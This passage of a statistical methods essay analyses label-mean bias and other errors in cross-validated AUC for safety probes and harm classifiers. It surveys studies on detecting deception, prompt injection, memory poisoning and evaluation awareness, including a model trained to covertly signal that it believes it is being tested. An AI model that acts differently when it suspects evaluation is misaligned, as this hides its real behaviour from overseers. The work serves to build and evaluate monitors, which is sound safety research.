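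Averaging over layers of one language model reduces the noise much less, because every layer's probe is tested on the same five harmful transcripts. The bias can also exaggerate differences between layers. If the true AUC rises from 0.64 in an early layer to 0.92 in a late one, the pooled estimates rise from 0.52 to 0.91, a gain of 0.39 instead of 0.28.

Comparing two probes on the same transcripts cancels part of the noise, because both are scored on the same easy and hard cases. *EventGPT* (2026), a study of models trained on bank customers' histories, reports a standard error of about 0.006 for each model's AUC and about 0.005 for the difference between two models. If the errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.0085. Label-mean bias doesn't cancel this way if one probe is more heavily regularised than the other, so it can still determine which probe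 scores higher when the two are close.

### The variance of cross-validation

The Hanley-McNeil formula treats the probe as fixed, but cross-validation trains many probes on overlapping data. O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, give an exact account of the variance this produces. Each example affects the estimate through its own test result and through the models that it helps to train. For k-fold cross-validation and measures that average over single examples, the variance is approximately

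(V + T + 2C) / N,

where V is the variance of an example's effect when it is tested, T is the variance of its effect when it is used for training, and C is the covariance of the two effects. Formulas for a fixed model keep only V. The other terms vanish to this order when the evaluation uses the same smooth loss that training minimised, but can remain when it uses a different measure.

For AUC, O'Connell and Speiser divide each class's variance, V, by that class's share of the data. With five positives, the harmful class therefore contributes its variance divided by five, however many harmless transcripts there are. This matches the Hanley-McNeil result. However, a large-sample approximation may be inaccurate with so few positives.

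Their theory also separates sampling variance from split noise, the variation from dividing the same data into folds differently. Repeated random splits and the bootstrap test some examples more often than others, which adds split noise. K-fold cross-validation tests every example equally often, so its variance hardly depends on the number of folds. Under reasonable conditions on the model, leave-one-out has the lowest variance of any k-fold scheme.

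This conflicts with the common warning that leave-one-out can have high variance. Baygin and colleagues give this warning because the method's predictions are strongly coupled, but they present it as a tendency that depends on the learner and the data. The new result gives conditions under which the warning is wrong, but only for measures such as the Brier score. For AUC, O'Connell and Speiser assume that one model scores both members of a pair, which is never true of pooled leave-one-out.

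Choosing between pooling and averaging means trading bias for variance. Parker and colleagues expect pooling to have lower variance, but they expect the difference to be noticeable only when there are few folds or examples. Montoya Perez and colleagues note that averaging removes the bias from pooling but gives highly variable AUCs on small datasets.

### Near-duplicates across folds

Leave-one-out assumes the held-out example is new to the probe. If a team drew several responses from one prompt, or paraphrased a few harmful prompts to get more data, the probe trains on close copies of the transcript it then scores. Baygin and colleagues give the example of 600 brain recordings from 30 people, which count as only 30 independent cases if the aim is to classify new people.

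With five positives, one repeated prompt can outweigh label-mean bias. Suppose a probe has an AUC of 0.76 on new prompts, but two of the five harmful transcripts come from the same prompt. When either is held out, training on the other leads the probe to rank it above every harmless transcript. The AUC would then be 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.76, or 0.86. This leak adds 0.10, while label-mean bias at this AUC subtracts about 0.05. The combined estimate could look accurate, but the two errors don't cancel in general.

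Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, measured a larger leak. They tested classifiers that detect a language model's wrong answers, using several questions about each of a set of scientists. On questions where Llama had the required knowledge, a small neural network trained on its hidden states had an AUC of 0.765 when all questions about a person stayed in the same fold (the paper's text gives 0.730) and 0.904 when the questions were split at random. Across three language models and two sets of questions, random splitting raised the network's AUC by 0.14 to 0.22, though part of that may come from comparing cross-validation with a single test split. Random splitting raised the AUC of a second classifier, which used the effects of deleting keywords from the question, by only 0.01 to 0.05.

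Other probing studies found almost no leakage. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) kept all variants of a problem in one fold and got AUCs within 0.003 of the ungrouped ones on five models. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) found that grouping lowered scores by less than 0.007 for most models and by 0.019 at most. The probes in both studies were nearly perfect even with grouped folds, so leakage had little room to raise their scores, and its effect could still be larger on a harder task.

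Near-copies with the opposite label have the reverse effect. Many probing datasets consist of matched pairs, such as a true and a false version of the same statement. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, split such pairs at random, which often put one member in the training set and the other in the test set. The probe's accuracy at one layer was 0.244, well below chance, and keeping each pair on the same side of the split raised it to 0.56. Leave-one-out would be particularly bad here because the twin of every held-out example stays in the training set. A below-chance result on paired data may therefore be unrelated to the training label mean.

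When examples are related, a standard error formula that ignores their correlation also underestimates the noise. In a simulation with twelve correlated rows per bank customer, *EventGPT* reports a standard error of 0.0102 when the formula ignores the correlation and 0.0129 when it accounts for it.

### Picking the best layer

A team rarely trains one probe. It may try all 32 layers of a language model, several penalties and several ways of averaging activations, then report the best AUC. If K settings are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by roughly

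σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/K),

an approximation that *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* also uses. Here σ is the standard error of one estimate and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For 32 layers with a true AUC of 0.64 and five positives, the excess is about 0.25. Errors in neighbouring layers are far from independent, though. With a correlation of 0.9 between layers, the excess would be about 0.08, still two-thirds of the label-mean bias and in the opposite direction.

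The effects measured in larger probing studies are smaller. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) compared the best of 12 layers with a layer chosen on other folds, and the best layer's accuracy was 0.001 to 0.019 higher, depending on the task. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports AUC differences of +0.005 and −0.026 between standard and nested cross-validation. But its standard version used a fixed number of dimensions instead of the best-scoring one, so the comparison isn't a strong test of selection.

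Preparing the data outside the inner folds can also leak information. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) checked this for probes that distinguish human from AI-written chat messages. Refitting every step inside the inner folds changed the separation d' by −0.03 on average, ranging from −0.20 to +0.12. At a separation of 2, the average change lowers AUC by about 0.003.

The choice of layer is often unstable. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used cross-validation to choose among eight layers in each of 50 random splits of 444 coding tasks. One layer was chosen 16 times, another 13 times, and each of the other six at least twice. Yen's results depended even more on the layer. A probe trained on one kind of conflict between a model's memory and its input had an AUC of 0.98 on a related task at layer 28, but 0.53 at layer 22. Random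 directions in the activations of layer 28 had AUCs from 0.09 to 0.91. After Yen corrected for testing 21 layers, the probe beat random directions only at layer 28, and only for some ways of drawing those directions.

A permutation test can account for the search over layers or settings if it repeats the search on shuffled labels. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) does this for a scan of 29 layers, and *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) does it for content-filter probes, taking the best of 64 settings in each of 200 shuffles. Such a test shows whether a probe found any signal, but not how much too high the reported AUC is.

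A team with separate test data can avoid the inflation by choosing the layer on the training data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does this and keeps matched pairs in the same fold when choosing the layer. A team with five positives in total has no separate test data, so it would have to choose the layer by nested cross-validation or fix it in advance.

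### Leaving out whole groups

To avoid leakage, an evaluator can hold out a whole prompt family, topic or dataset at a time. This tests generalisation better, but pooling the scores can make label-mean bias far worse because the share of harmful examples often varies widely between sources of safety data.

If a dataset has four sources of 50 transcripts each, with 40, 2, 2 and 2 harmful ones, holding out the first source leaves 6 harmful transcripts among the 150 in training, or 4%. Holding out any other source leaves 44, or 29%. The log-odds of these two shares differ by 2.3, about ten times the gap of 0.224 for a single held-out transcript in the team's data.

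| Harmful transcript from | Harmless transcript from | Pairs | Effect on the harmful transcript's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| First source | Another source | 5,760 | −2.3 |
| Another source | First source | 60 | +2.3 |
| First source | First source | 400 | none |
| Another source | Another source | 864 | none |

The shift works against the harmful transcript in 81% of the 7,084 pairs. In the one-feature model without shrinkage, a probe with a true AUC of 0.92 would have a pooled AUC of 0.76, and one with a true AUC of 0.76 would drop to 0.29. These losses are much larger than the sampling error, which is about 0.03 for the better probe if a single model scores all 200 transcripts.

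Computing an AUC within each source and averaging the four avoids the shift, because the same probe scores both members of every pair. But this average is noisier, with a standard error of about 0.06, because three of the four AUCs depend on two harmful transcripts each. It also leaves out comparisons between sources, so it can't show whether one alarm threshold would work for all of them.

*Characterizing Scanpath Decoding Pipelines with Perturbation Profiles* (2026) measured a bias of this kind in classifiers that distinguish native from non-native readers by their eye movements. All recordings from one person have the same label. On shuffled labels, the pooled AUC averaged 0.41 when the folds had unequal class shares and 0.48 to 0.49 when they were balanced. Calculating the AUC within each balanced fold and then averaging gave 0.49 to 0.51.

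A low pooled AUC on held-out datasets doesn't prove label-mean bias. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes to detect malicious prompts from 18 datasets, six of them entirely malicious and five entirely benign. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 in ordinary five-fold cross-validation and 0.912 when Fomin held out one dataset at a time and pooled the scores. Without class weights, holding out a malicious dataset of 10,000 prompts instead of a benign one would shift the log-odds by about 0.4. But Fomin used scikit-learn's balanced class weights, which should remove this shift.

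The drop in pooled AUC probably comes mostly from probes learning features of the datasets instead of features of attacks. On the six datasets with official test sets, leaving the whole dataset out of training lowered accuracy by 1 to 25 percentage points. Accuracy at a fixed threshold doesn't depend on ranking scores from different probes. Differences in score scale between probes may still explain part of the drop, but averaging AUC within datasets can't show how much, because 11 of the datasets contain only one class and AUC requires both.

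### From labelled examples to deployment

The errors discussed so far affect how well an estimate describes performance on data like the labelled set. A deployed monitor will run on data from other users and tasks, and with other kinds of harm. The resulting change in performance can be larger than the label-mean bias, but correcting that bias doesn't affect it, because it comes from the change in data and not from the cross-validation calculation.

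*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that the AUC of probes on medical questions fell by an average of 0.21 when the collection of texts changed. Changing only the writing style lowered it by about 0.09. Zolfaghari's probes separated models fine-tuned on correct and incorrect answers with AUCs above 0.999 for most models, but fell to near chance on paraphrases of the same questions. A cross-validated AUC can therefore be accurate for the original questions and still be almost useless for predicting performance on paraphrases.

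Holding out whole datasets gives some idea of how much performance could drop, but only for differences that the available datasets contain. In Fomin's tests, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the attacks in one held-out dataset of injected tool outputs, and a probe on the 2-billion-parameter Qwen-3.5 caught none. Fomin warns that the method understates the drop in deployment when the datasets were built in similar ways, and that it doesn't test whether the monitor withstands attackers who adapt to it.

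How a team finds its harmful examples also limits what it can measure with them. If reviewers found all five by searching for suspicious keywords, as METR did for part of its dataset, every resampling scheme would test the probe only on harmful transcripts that contain those keywords. To estimate how much other harm the probe misses, the team would have to label transcripts that the search didn't select.

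## Do published evaluations of probes and harm classifiers suffer from it?

Most published evaluations don't suffer from label-mean bias, because most safety researchers have enough labelled data to set some aside for testing. The bias arises when an evaluation trains several models whose training labels depend on which example is being tested, then ranks all their scores together. An ordinary train/test split uses one model, so any error in its training label mean is the same for every test example and doesn't change the ranking. Repeating the split with new random seeds also avoids the bias if the evaluator calculates an AUC for each seed and averages the AUCs.

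No published work appears to measure label-mean bias in an activation probe or a text-based harm classifier. But the published designs show which results could contain the bias, and the formula gives a rough estimate of its size. A few evaluations rank scores from different models together, and one probably reports a pooled leave-one-out AUC for a probe.

### Probes trained on a handful of positives

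Tyagi and Heimersheim come closest to the team's situation. They trained probes on as few as 1 to 10 positives, with 1,750 negatives in the spam task and 340 in the honesty task. The spam probes used activations from the language model Gemma-2-9b, and the honesty probes used activations from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to contradict its beliefs. In both tasks they kept only examples where the model seemed able to answer correctly, so that the probes would detect the behaviour rather than an inability to answer correctly.

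They compared 13 probes. One was an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token. The other 12 combined four ways of summarising the tokens with three ways of scoring the result:

- a linear probe on the activations
- a linear probe on features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a long list of mostly inactive features
- a cosine probe, which measures whether the activation points more towards the average positive or the average negative.

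For each of ten random seeds, they reshuffled the data, trained the probes and scored them on a separate test set with equal numbers of positives and negatives. The table gives the effect of training on all the negatives rather than a subset equal in number to the positives, averaged over the five probes with the highest AUCs.

| Test data | Positives in training | Change in AUC | Change in recall at 1% false positives |
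|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Spam emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| Honesty | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| Honesty | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Spam text messages (trained on emails) | 1–10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| Spam text messages (trained on emails) | 50–150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

A single probe scored the whole test set each time, so label-mean bias can't explain these differences. Pooled leave-one-out could have produced similar ones even if true performance hadn't changed. The gap in log-odds is 0.446 with 5 positives and 5 negatives, but 0.224 with 5 positives and 1,750 negatives. If an unweighted classifier had a true AUC of 0.76 on both datasets, its expected pooled AUCs would be 0.65 and 0.71. The extra negatives would appear to add 0.056 to the AUC without improving how the classifier ranks new emails.

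Their linear probes would probably have been less exposed than that, because they used scikit-learn's balanced class weights and its liblinear solver, which penalizes the intercept as well as the weights. The cosine probe may be more exposed. An average of four noisy vectors tends to be longer than an average of five, because less of the noise cancels, and cosine similarity divides by that length. If the activations share a large common component, a held-out positive would look less similar to the average positive than it should. This resembles the midpoint problem of the difference-of-means probe, and it is also an inference.

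Tyagi and Heimersheim also asked GPT-4o-mini to write extra spam emails based on the few real ones. Doubling the number of positives this way raised AUC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104 on average, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Multiplying the positives by 10 or 20 made the results worse.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, covered far more tasks, using 113 binary classification datasets that included ones for spam, toxicity and hate speech. They tested whether probes on autoencoder features add anything to five standard methods, such as logistic regression and nearest neighbours. The data-scarcity experiment used 20 training set sizes from 2 to 1,024. The class-imbalance experiment varied the share of positives from 5% to 95%, using the same share in the training and test sets. Every dataset had at least 100 test examples,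 and the average was 1,945.

In both experiments, they chose a method and its settings by validation AUC and then reported the chosen method's test AUC. Adding the autoencoder probes to the options did not meaningfully improve results on average at any training set size or class balance. Each reported AUC comes from one model's scores on separate test data, so these results are also free of label-mean bias.

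The bias could still have affected their choice of settings, which they made by cross-validation on small datasets, but they averaged the AUCs of the validation sets instead of pooling the scores. With up to 3 examples, they chose the setting with the highest AUC on the training data. They used leave-two-out cross-validation for 4 to 12 examples, six folds for 13 to 128, and a single validation split for more than 128.

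Two held-out examples have an AUC only if their labels differ. The same model then scores both, so the label mean has no effect, and leave-two-out becomes the leave-pair-out method that Smith and colleagues compared with leave-one-out. If half the examples are positive, 36 of the 66 possible pairs have different labels when there are 12 examples, and 4 of the 6 when there are 4. A classifier can only rank each pair correctly, incorrectly or as a tie, so with 4 examples several of the ten candidate settings will often have the same score. That makes the choice of settings unreliable, but the test AUC correctly reflects the performance of the chosen settings.

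### Detectors trained on more data

Other studies of deception, hallucination and self-harm had more positive examples. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes probes for sabotage and deception. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) trains probes to tell true answers from false ones, and *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) does the same for Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) covers social media posts about self-harm.

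| Study | Labelled data | How the AUC was obtained |
|---|---|---|
| *Telling FIBS* | 3,000 to 152,980 training rows; half deceptive in the smaller sets | Separate test environments |
| Aiersilan | 400 answers per dataset, half of them false | Stratified split, 20% for testing |
| *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* | At least 10 examples in the smaller class | Stratified three-fold cross-validation |
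| *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* | 400 posts in one dataset, 600 in another | Average over five stratified folds |

The self-harm probes use logistic regression with a ridge penalty, and pooled leave-one-out can badly distort the evaluation of this type of model. Averaging within folds avoids this. At the best layer, the probes' AUCs on the 400 posts ranged from 0.703 to 0.817 across four language models. Aiersilan's linear probes had AUCs from 0.904 to 1.000 across three models and four datasets.

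The Hinglish study excludes any condition with fewer than 10 examples in the smaller class, on the grounds that an AUC from so few is unstable. This rule is meant to limit noise, but it also removes the cases where label-mean bias would be largest. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* similarly does not report recall at a 1% false-positive rate for test sets with fewer than 100 negatives, but neither rule helps a team that has only five positives.

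Having a low share of positives isn't enough to cause the problem. *Why Do Self-Harm Prediction Models Struggle to Generalise?* (2026) uses 399,111 emergency department notes from one hospital, of which 1.4% record self-harm. That is about 5,600 positives, so leaving one out would shift the log-odds of self-harm in the training data by only 0.0002.

*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) presents a detector for prompts that try to get round a model's safety training. The detector has no separate classifier to train, so its development needs 65.9% to 75.0% fewer labelled examples than that of a comparable classifier. The reported results still come from separate test splits. Needing fewer examples for development may leave more labelled data for testing, which would make leave-one-out less necessary.

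### Evaluations that rank scores from different models

*Confidence Without Cause* (2026) is the probe study most likely to have used pooled leave-one-out. It uses hidden states to predict whether a language model is sensitive to misleading shortcuts in physics questions, leaving out one of 135 families of related questions at a time. The main hidden-state monitor has an AUC of 0.760, and at a 10% false-positive rate it misses 71% of the positives.

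The study reports an AUC of 0.742 for a neural-network probe, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.655 to 0.821. The Hanley-McNeil formula gives almost exactly that width for 135 independent examples split equally between two classes, so each family probably counts as one example with one label. If so, no fold contains both classes, which means AUC can't be computed within a fold and the reported AUC must come from pooled scores.

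The expected bias is small because there are many more positives than in the team's case. With 135 examples in roughly equal classes, the gap is 0.03. A well-scaled probe with a true AUC of 0.76 would lose less than 0.01, well below the standard error of about 0.04, but with a shrinkage factor of 0.1 it would lose 0.07. Only trained detectors would be affected. A language model that judged the same questions without training had a mean AUC of 0.480, and leaving out examples can't have changed its scores. Any bias therefore makes the probes look slightly less useful than they are.

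*Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) explicitly pools held-out predictions from five folds, and reports an AUC of 0.990 for a random forest that detects attacks on an AI agent's stored memory. With 2,520 runs, the bias is negligible. Even with completely random folds and half the runs positive, the average training-set log-odds would differ by only about 0.002 between held-out positives and held-out negatives. The forest's AUC fell to 0.907 when the evaluation kept related runs together, so leakage had a far larger effect than the label mean could.

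David, Fomin and LeVi's *Latent Undertow* (2026) allows a direct comparison of pooling and averaging on safety probes. They trained five kinds of probe to detect malicious prompts from Llama-3.1-8B's activations. Following Fomin's method, they held out each of 29 datasets in turn. Only seven contained both malicious and harmless prompts, so they calculated the AUCs on those.

| Probe | Averaged AUC | Pooled AUC | Difference |
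|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | 0.814 | 0.796 | −0.018 |
| Linear, mean of last 16 tokens | 0.863 | 0.845 | −0.018 |
| Neural network, all tokens | 0.844 | 0.747 | −0.097 |
| Attention, all tokens | 0.918 | 0.810 | −0.108 |
| Maximum-based, all tokens | 0.879 | 0.839 | −0.040 |

Pooling lowered every AUC, as label-mean bias would. It also moved the attention probe from first place by averaged AUC to third by pooled AUC. David and colleagues say the neural network's AUC dropped so much because its scores aren't comparable between held-out datasets, even though it still ranks examples well within each dataset.

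David and colleagues used balanced class weights, which should cancel differences in the label mean between training sets if the software recomputed the weights for each one. Without weighting, the label mean could have affected their results. Holding out BIPIA, a dataset of 15,000 prompts that are 95% malicious, removes about a quarter of all malicious examples from training. This makes the training log-odds of a malicious label 0.30 lower than when SafeGuard, which is 30% malicious, is held out.

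A pooled AUC is also a harder test than an averaged one, because it compares malicious prompts from one dataset with harmless prompts from another. In the AgentDojo dataset, where 99% of prompts are malicious, the last-token linear probe classified only 21.7% of prompts correctly at the standard threshold. If most attacks in a dataset get low scores, they will rank below harmless prompts from other datasets, even when a single probe scores every prompt. The differences in the table therefore don't measure label-mean bias.

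Leave-one-out on small samples is more common in the related field of detecting suicide risk from recorded speech. The systematic review *Acoustic and Machine Learning Methods for Speech-Based Suicide Risk Assessment* (2025) lists at least four studies that used both leave-one-out and AUC, on samples of 68, 120, 281 and 379. These studies must have pooled their scores, unless they used another cross-validation scheme for the AUC.

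The review's list doesn't give the number of positives. In the sample of 68, label-mean bias would lower the AUC of a well-scaled classifier with a true AUC of 0.76 by 0.013 if half the sample were positive and by 0.028 if only ten were. Several other studies in the review, with samples of 16 to 60, used leave-one-out but reported accuracy, which label-mean bias seriously affects only when the classes are nearly equal in size.

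Medical researchers sometimes warn about the problem. *Cohort Effects, Not Treatment Response, Dominate Public Immunotherapy Cohorts* (2026) uses leave-one-out only as a secondary check, and includes a warning that AUCs below 0.5 are expected when there is no real signal, because of the shift in class balance. None of the safety studies above includes a similar warning, though most do not need one.

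In probing papers, "leave-one-out" sometimes means leaving out a group of examples rather than one. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) uses the term for probes that detect memorised text, with one of eight well-known passages held out at a time. Accuracy on a single held-out passage can be 0.979 or 0.958, so each fold must contain many test items. The study reports accuracy and includes shuffled-label controls, which stay within 0.13 of chance at every layer. A severe label-mean problem would have pushed those controls much further below chance.

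### Leave-one-out averages as predictors

The same arithmetic appears in research on AI agents, where it is easier to miss because no one trains a classifier. To find out how much of an agent's failure rate is due to task difficulty, researchers score each run by the failure rate of the same model's other runs on the same task. Because this leaves out the run's own result, every failed run gets a lower predicted risk than every successful run by that model on that task.

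Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, discusses this kind of score for attempts at mathematics problems. It is the training-mean predictor again, so its AUC within one problem is 0. Bulut splits the pooled AUC into two parts:

pooled AUC = λ × AUC within problems + (1 − λ) × AUC between problems,

where λ is the share of positive-negative pairs that come from the same problem. With many problems, λ is small, so the pooled AUC can be high even though the AUC within each problem is 0. In an ordinary pooled leave-one-out estimate, the whole dataset acts as one such problem. Then λ is 1 and nothing dilutes the effect.

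In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026), the leave-one-out score had a median AUC of 0.855 across 18 combinations of model and task type, while the estimated ceiling for predictions from difficulty alone had a median of 0.954. The shift in the average probably explains part of that difference. It can also affect comparisons between tasks with only a few runs each. For example, if a model fails three of four runs on one task and two of four on another, a failed run on the harder task and a successful run on the easier one both get a score of 2/3.

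### Are AUCs below chance a sign of the bias?

Probes for evaluation awareness, which try to detect whether a language model recognises that someone is testing it, often have weak results. Evaluation awareness matters because a model might behave better during a test than in real use. Pooled leave-one-out distorts results most when the signal is weak, so an AUC below 0.5 might seem to be evidence of this distortion.

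In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it believes it is being evaluated, without mentioning this in its reasoning. The symbol served as each answer's label. They then built ten linear probes from the original model's activations and applied them to the modified model before it wrote the symbol.

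The table compares two of the probes just before the model starts to reason. The first is the difference between average activations on prompts that announce an evaluation and on prompts that announce real use. The second uses the difference between passages of the original model's reasoning that mention being tested and passages that don't. The four benchmarks contain real user conversations (WildChat), reasoning problems (BBH) and prompts designed to study evaluation awareness.

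| Benchmark | Answers with the symbol | AUC, announced-context probe | AUC, reasoning-based probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 14.8% | 0.477 | 0.794 |
| BBH | 63.2% | 0.931 | 0.850 |
| EvalAwareBench | 11.7% | 0.494 | 0.512 |
| Triggers | 4.8% | 0.443 | 0.527 |

Label-mean bias does not affect these results, because Donnelly and colleagues tested their probes on separate data. They fixed each probe before testing it, chose its layer using labels from the original model, and used the same probe to score every answer behind a given AUC. Separate test data would not have been enough if they had refitted part of the detector for each test example using the other test labels, but they did not.

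Chance explains some of the low values. The confidence interval for 0.443 on Triggers runs from 0.385 to 0.502, which includes the chance level of 0.5. Chance can't explain all of them, because at the start of the reasoning the announced-context probe had an AUC of 0.427 on BBH, with an interval of 0.401 to 0.453, entirely below 0.5. Donnelly and colleagues also ran a control that learned nothing from the labels. They gave the original model an activation and asked whether it came from an evaluation or from deployment, and the answers had an even lower AUC on BBH, 0.196.

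BBH shows how a fixed score can fall so far below chance. Its prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the symbol with an AUC of 0.973. Any score that differs between the two types of prompt will therefore have an AUC far above or below 0.5. The modified model also responds to cues that a prompt is a test question, but its use of the symbol is weakly negatively related to how often the original model mentions the intention behind a test. A probe for awareness of that intention could easily rank the answers backwards.

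Random directions behave similarly. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.814 for its best probe on 120 held-out items. Ten random directions at the same layer averaged 0.476, with a standard deviation of 0.102. Sampling error on 120 items in two equal classes would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.05. The rest of the spread probably comes from real differences between the two groups of prompts, which a random direction picks up with an arbitrary sign. In Aiersilan's study, the detectors that measure disagreement between a model's sampled answers are also not fitted to the labels, and their AUCs ranged from 0.425 to 0.541.

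*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) also reports respectable AUCs, from 0.642 to 0.829, for difference-of-means probes of evaluation awareness built for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct from six datasets. A random control had an AUC of 0.517, and prompt length alone had 0.584. Each probe used the best of 80 layers, chosen on the same benchmark, which may have raised its AUC slightly.

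*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) finds that a probe can reliably tell evaluation prompts from deployment prompts, but its scores do little to predict which individual prompts lead the model to mention being tested. A probe's AUC can therefore go from good to poor because the label means something different, even if the evaluation has no errors.

Testing on new data can distinguish between the two explanations for an AUC below 0.5. If a fixed probe ranks examples backwards, reversing its scores will also give an AUC above 0.5 on new examples of the same kind. If label-mean bias caused the low AUC, reversing the scores won't help on new examples.

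### A strong high-dimensional probe

The first of three typical configurations is a probe on full activation vectors with an AUC near 0.98. Published probes have scored higher. David and colleagues' last-token linear probe had an AUC of 0.998 in five-fold cross-validation, and Aiersilan's had 0.997 or 0.998 on one hallucination benchmark. But these probes were trained on far more than five positive examples, with about 44,000 in each of David and colleagues' training sets and about 140 in each of Aiersilan's. A probe trained on five might not reach 0.98, in which case the calculation for a weaker probe would apply.

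The size of the bias for a strong probe is an inference. With the team's five positives, the formula gives an AUC loss of only 0.002 without shrinkage, but a shrinkage factor of 0.1 would lower an AUC of 0.983 to 0.944. Montoya Perez and colleagues' result with 1,000 features also suggests a small bias, although their penalised intercept may have helped keep it small.

A loss of 0.002 would matter little in a typical comparison of probes. For example, *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that one universal deception probe improved AUC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception after seeing the results improved it by 0.108. A loss of 0.04 from heavy shrinkage would be larger than the universal probe's improvement.

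### A weak probe with a heavy penalty or few dimensions

Results from medical data, public machine-learning datasets and simulations show directly that the bias can be severe in this configuration. The clearest example is Austin and colleagues' AUCs of 0 under strong penalties. Applying these results to activation probes is an inference, but a small one, because the probes use the same classifier, regularised logistic regression.

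Safety researchers use such probes. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) reduces activations to their top 100 principal components and trains penalised logistic regression on selected components. It trains on one deception dataset and tests on three others, so its transfer results don't contain the bias. A team that used the same method on a dataset with only five positives and evaluated it with pooled leave-one-out would be exposed to the bias.

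Donnelly and colleagues' reasoning-based probe had a median AUC of 0.661 across the four benchmarks, which is a realistic level of signal. If a logistic probe of that quality had been trained on the team's data, its expected pooled AUC would be 0.56 without shrinkage and 0.18 with a shrinkage factor of 0.2. The team might conclude from an AUC of 0.56 that the model has no usable internal signal, while an AUC of 0.18 would look like a coding error.

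A heavy penalty can also be chosen by accident. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), a harm probe trained on 100 examples per class had a cross-validated AUC of about 1 at every penalty strength. The code broke the tie by taking the first strength in its list, which was the strongest. The resulting probe had very small weights and almost the same direction as the difference between the class averages. The study reports this version only as a sensitivity check.

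Suppose such a probe has a true AUC of 0.983, a free intercept and 100 examples per class. The gap is only 0.02. With a shrinkage factor of 0.01, the expected pooled AUC is still 0.95, but with a factor of 0.001 it is below 0.01. Having 100 positives therefore doesn't prevent a large bias when the probe's scores hardly vary.

### A text classifier with five positives

The third configuration covers three ways of using a language model as a harm classifier, and no study appears to have measured the bias in any of them. If the model follows a fixed prompt and the team doesn't train or calibrate it, the bias is zero by construction. The jailbreak study used Llama Guard 3 this way as a baseline, without fine-tuning it for the task.

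If the team puts its labelled examples in the prompt, the bias depends on how closely the model follows their label frequencies. In the earlier case of 20 examples, 5 of them harmful, a model that followed the frequencies completely would have a gap of 0.29. With well-scaled scores, a classifier with a true AUC of 0.92 would then have an expected pooled AUC of 0.91, and one with a true AUC of 0.76 would have 0.69.

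Fine-tuning is harder to assess. With 1,000 transcripts, the labels' contribution to the average gradient on the classifier's output bias differs by only 1/999 between the two kinds of fold at the start of training. A short run at a low learning rate may stop long before this difference builds up to the full gap of 0.224. A long run may reach the full gap, but by then the network has usually fitted its training labels closely and spread its scores widely, so the gap matters less. Both arguments suggest that label-mean bias is small in ordinary fine-tuning, but they are theoretical, and a classifier trained with a strong penalty, or a frozen network with only a small trained output layer, could behave more like the weak probe above.

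Random variation between training runs may distort pooled estimates more than label-mean bias does. Two fine-tuning runs on nearly identical data can produce scores on different scales, and pooling would rank those scores against each other. But leave-one-out would require 1,000 fine-tuning runs for the team's 1,000 transcripts, so this problem is unlikely except on very small datasets.

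## How can the bias be removed or avoided?

Label-mean bias arises when the training label mean depends on the held-out label and the ranking mixes scores from different probes. A team can remove it either by keeping the label mean constant across training sets or by comparing two transcripts only when the same probe scored both. Neither approach makes up for having just five harmful transcripts, because a probe that scores a held-out harmful transcript has trained on at most four others.

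### As many folds as positives

The easiest remedy for the team is stratified five-fold cross-validation, which puts one harmful transcript in each fold, so the training label mean stays at 0.5% for every fold. Each fold's AUC is the share of its 199 harmless transcripts that score below the harmful one, and the estimate is the mean of the five AUCs.

Tsamardinos and colleagues advise using as many folds as possible while keeping the class shares in each fold close to those of the whole dataset. With five positives, that means five folds. With 50 positives, a team could use five, ten, 25 or 50 folds.

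Averaging within folds uses only 995 of the 4,975 harmful-harmless pairs, but this hardly matters because most of the noise comes from the five harmful transcripts. The Hanley-McNeil formula gives a standard error of 0.126 at an AUC of 0.76 with either number of pairs. The high variance that Montoya Perez and colleagues warn about is mainly a problem when both classes are small. With 5 harmful and 5 harmless transcripts, averaging within folds would raise the standard error from 0.16 to 0.19.

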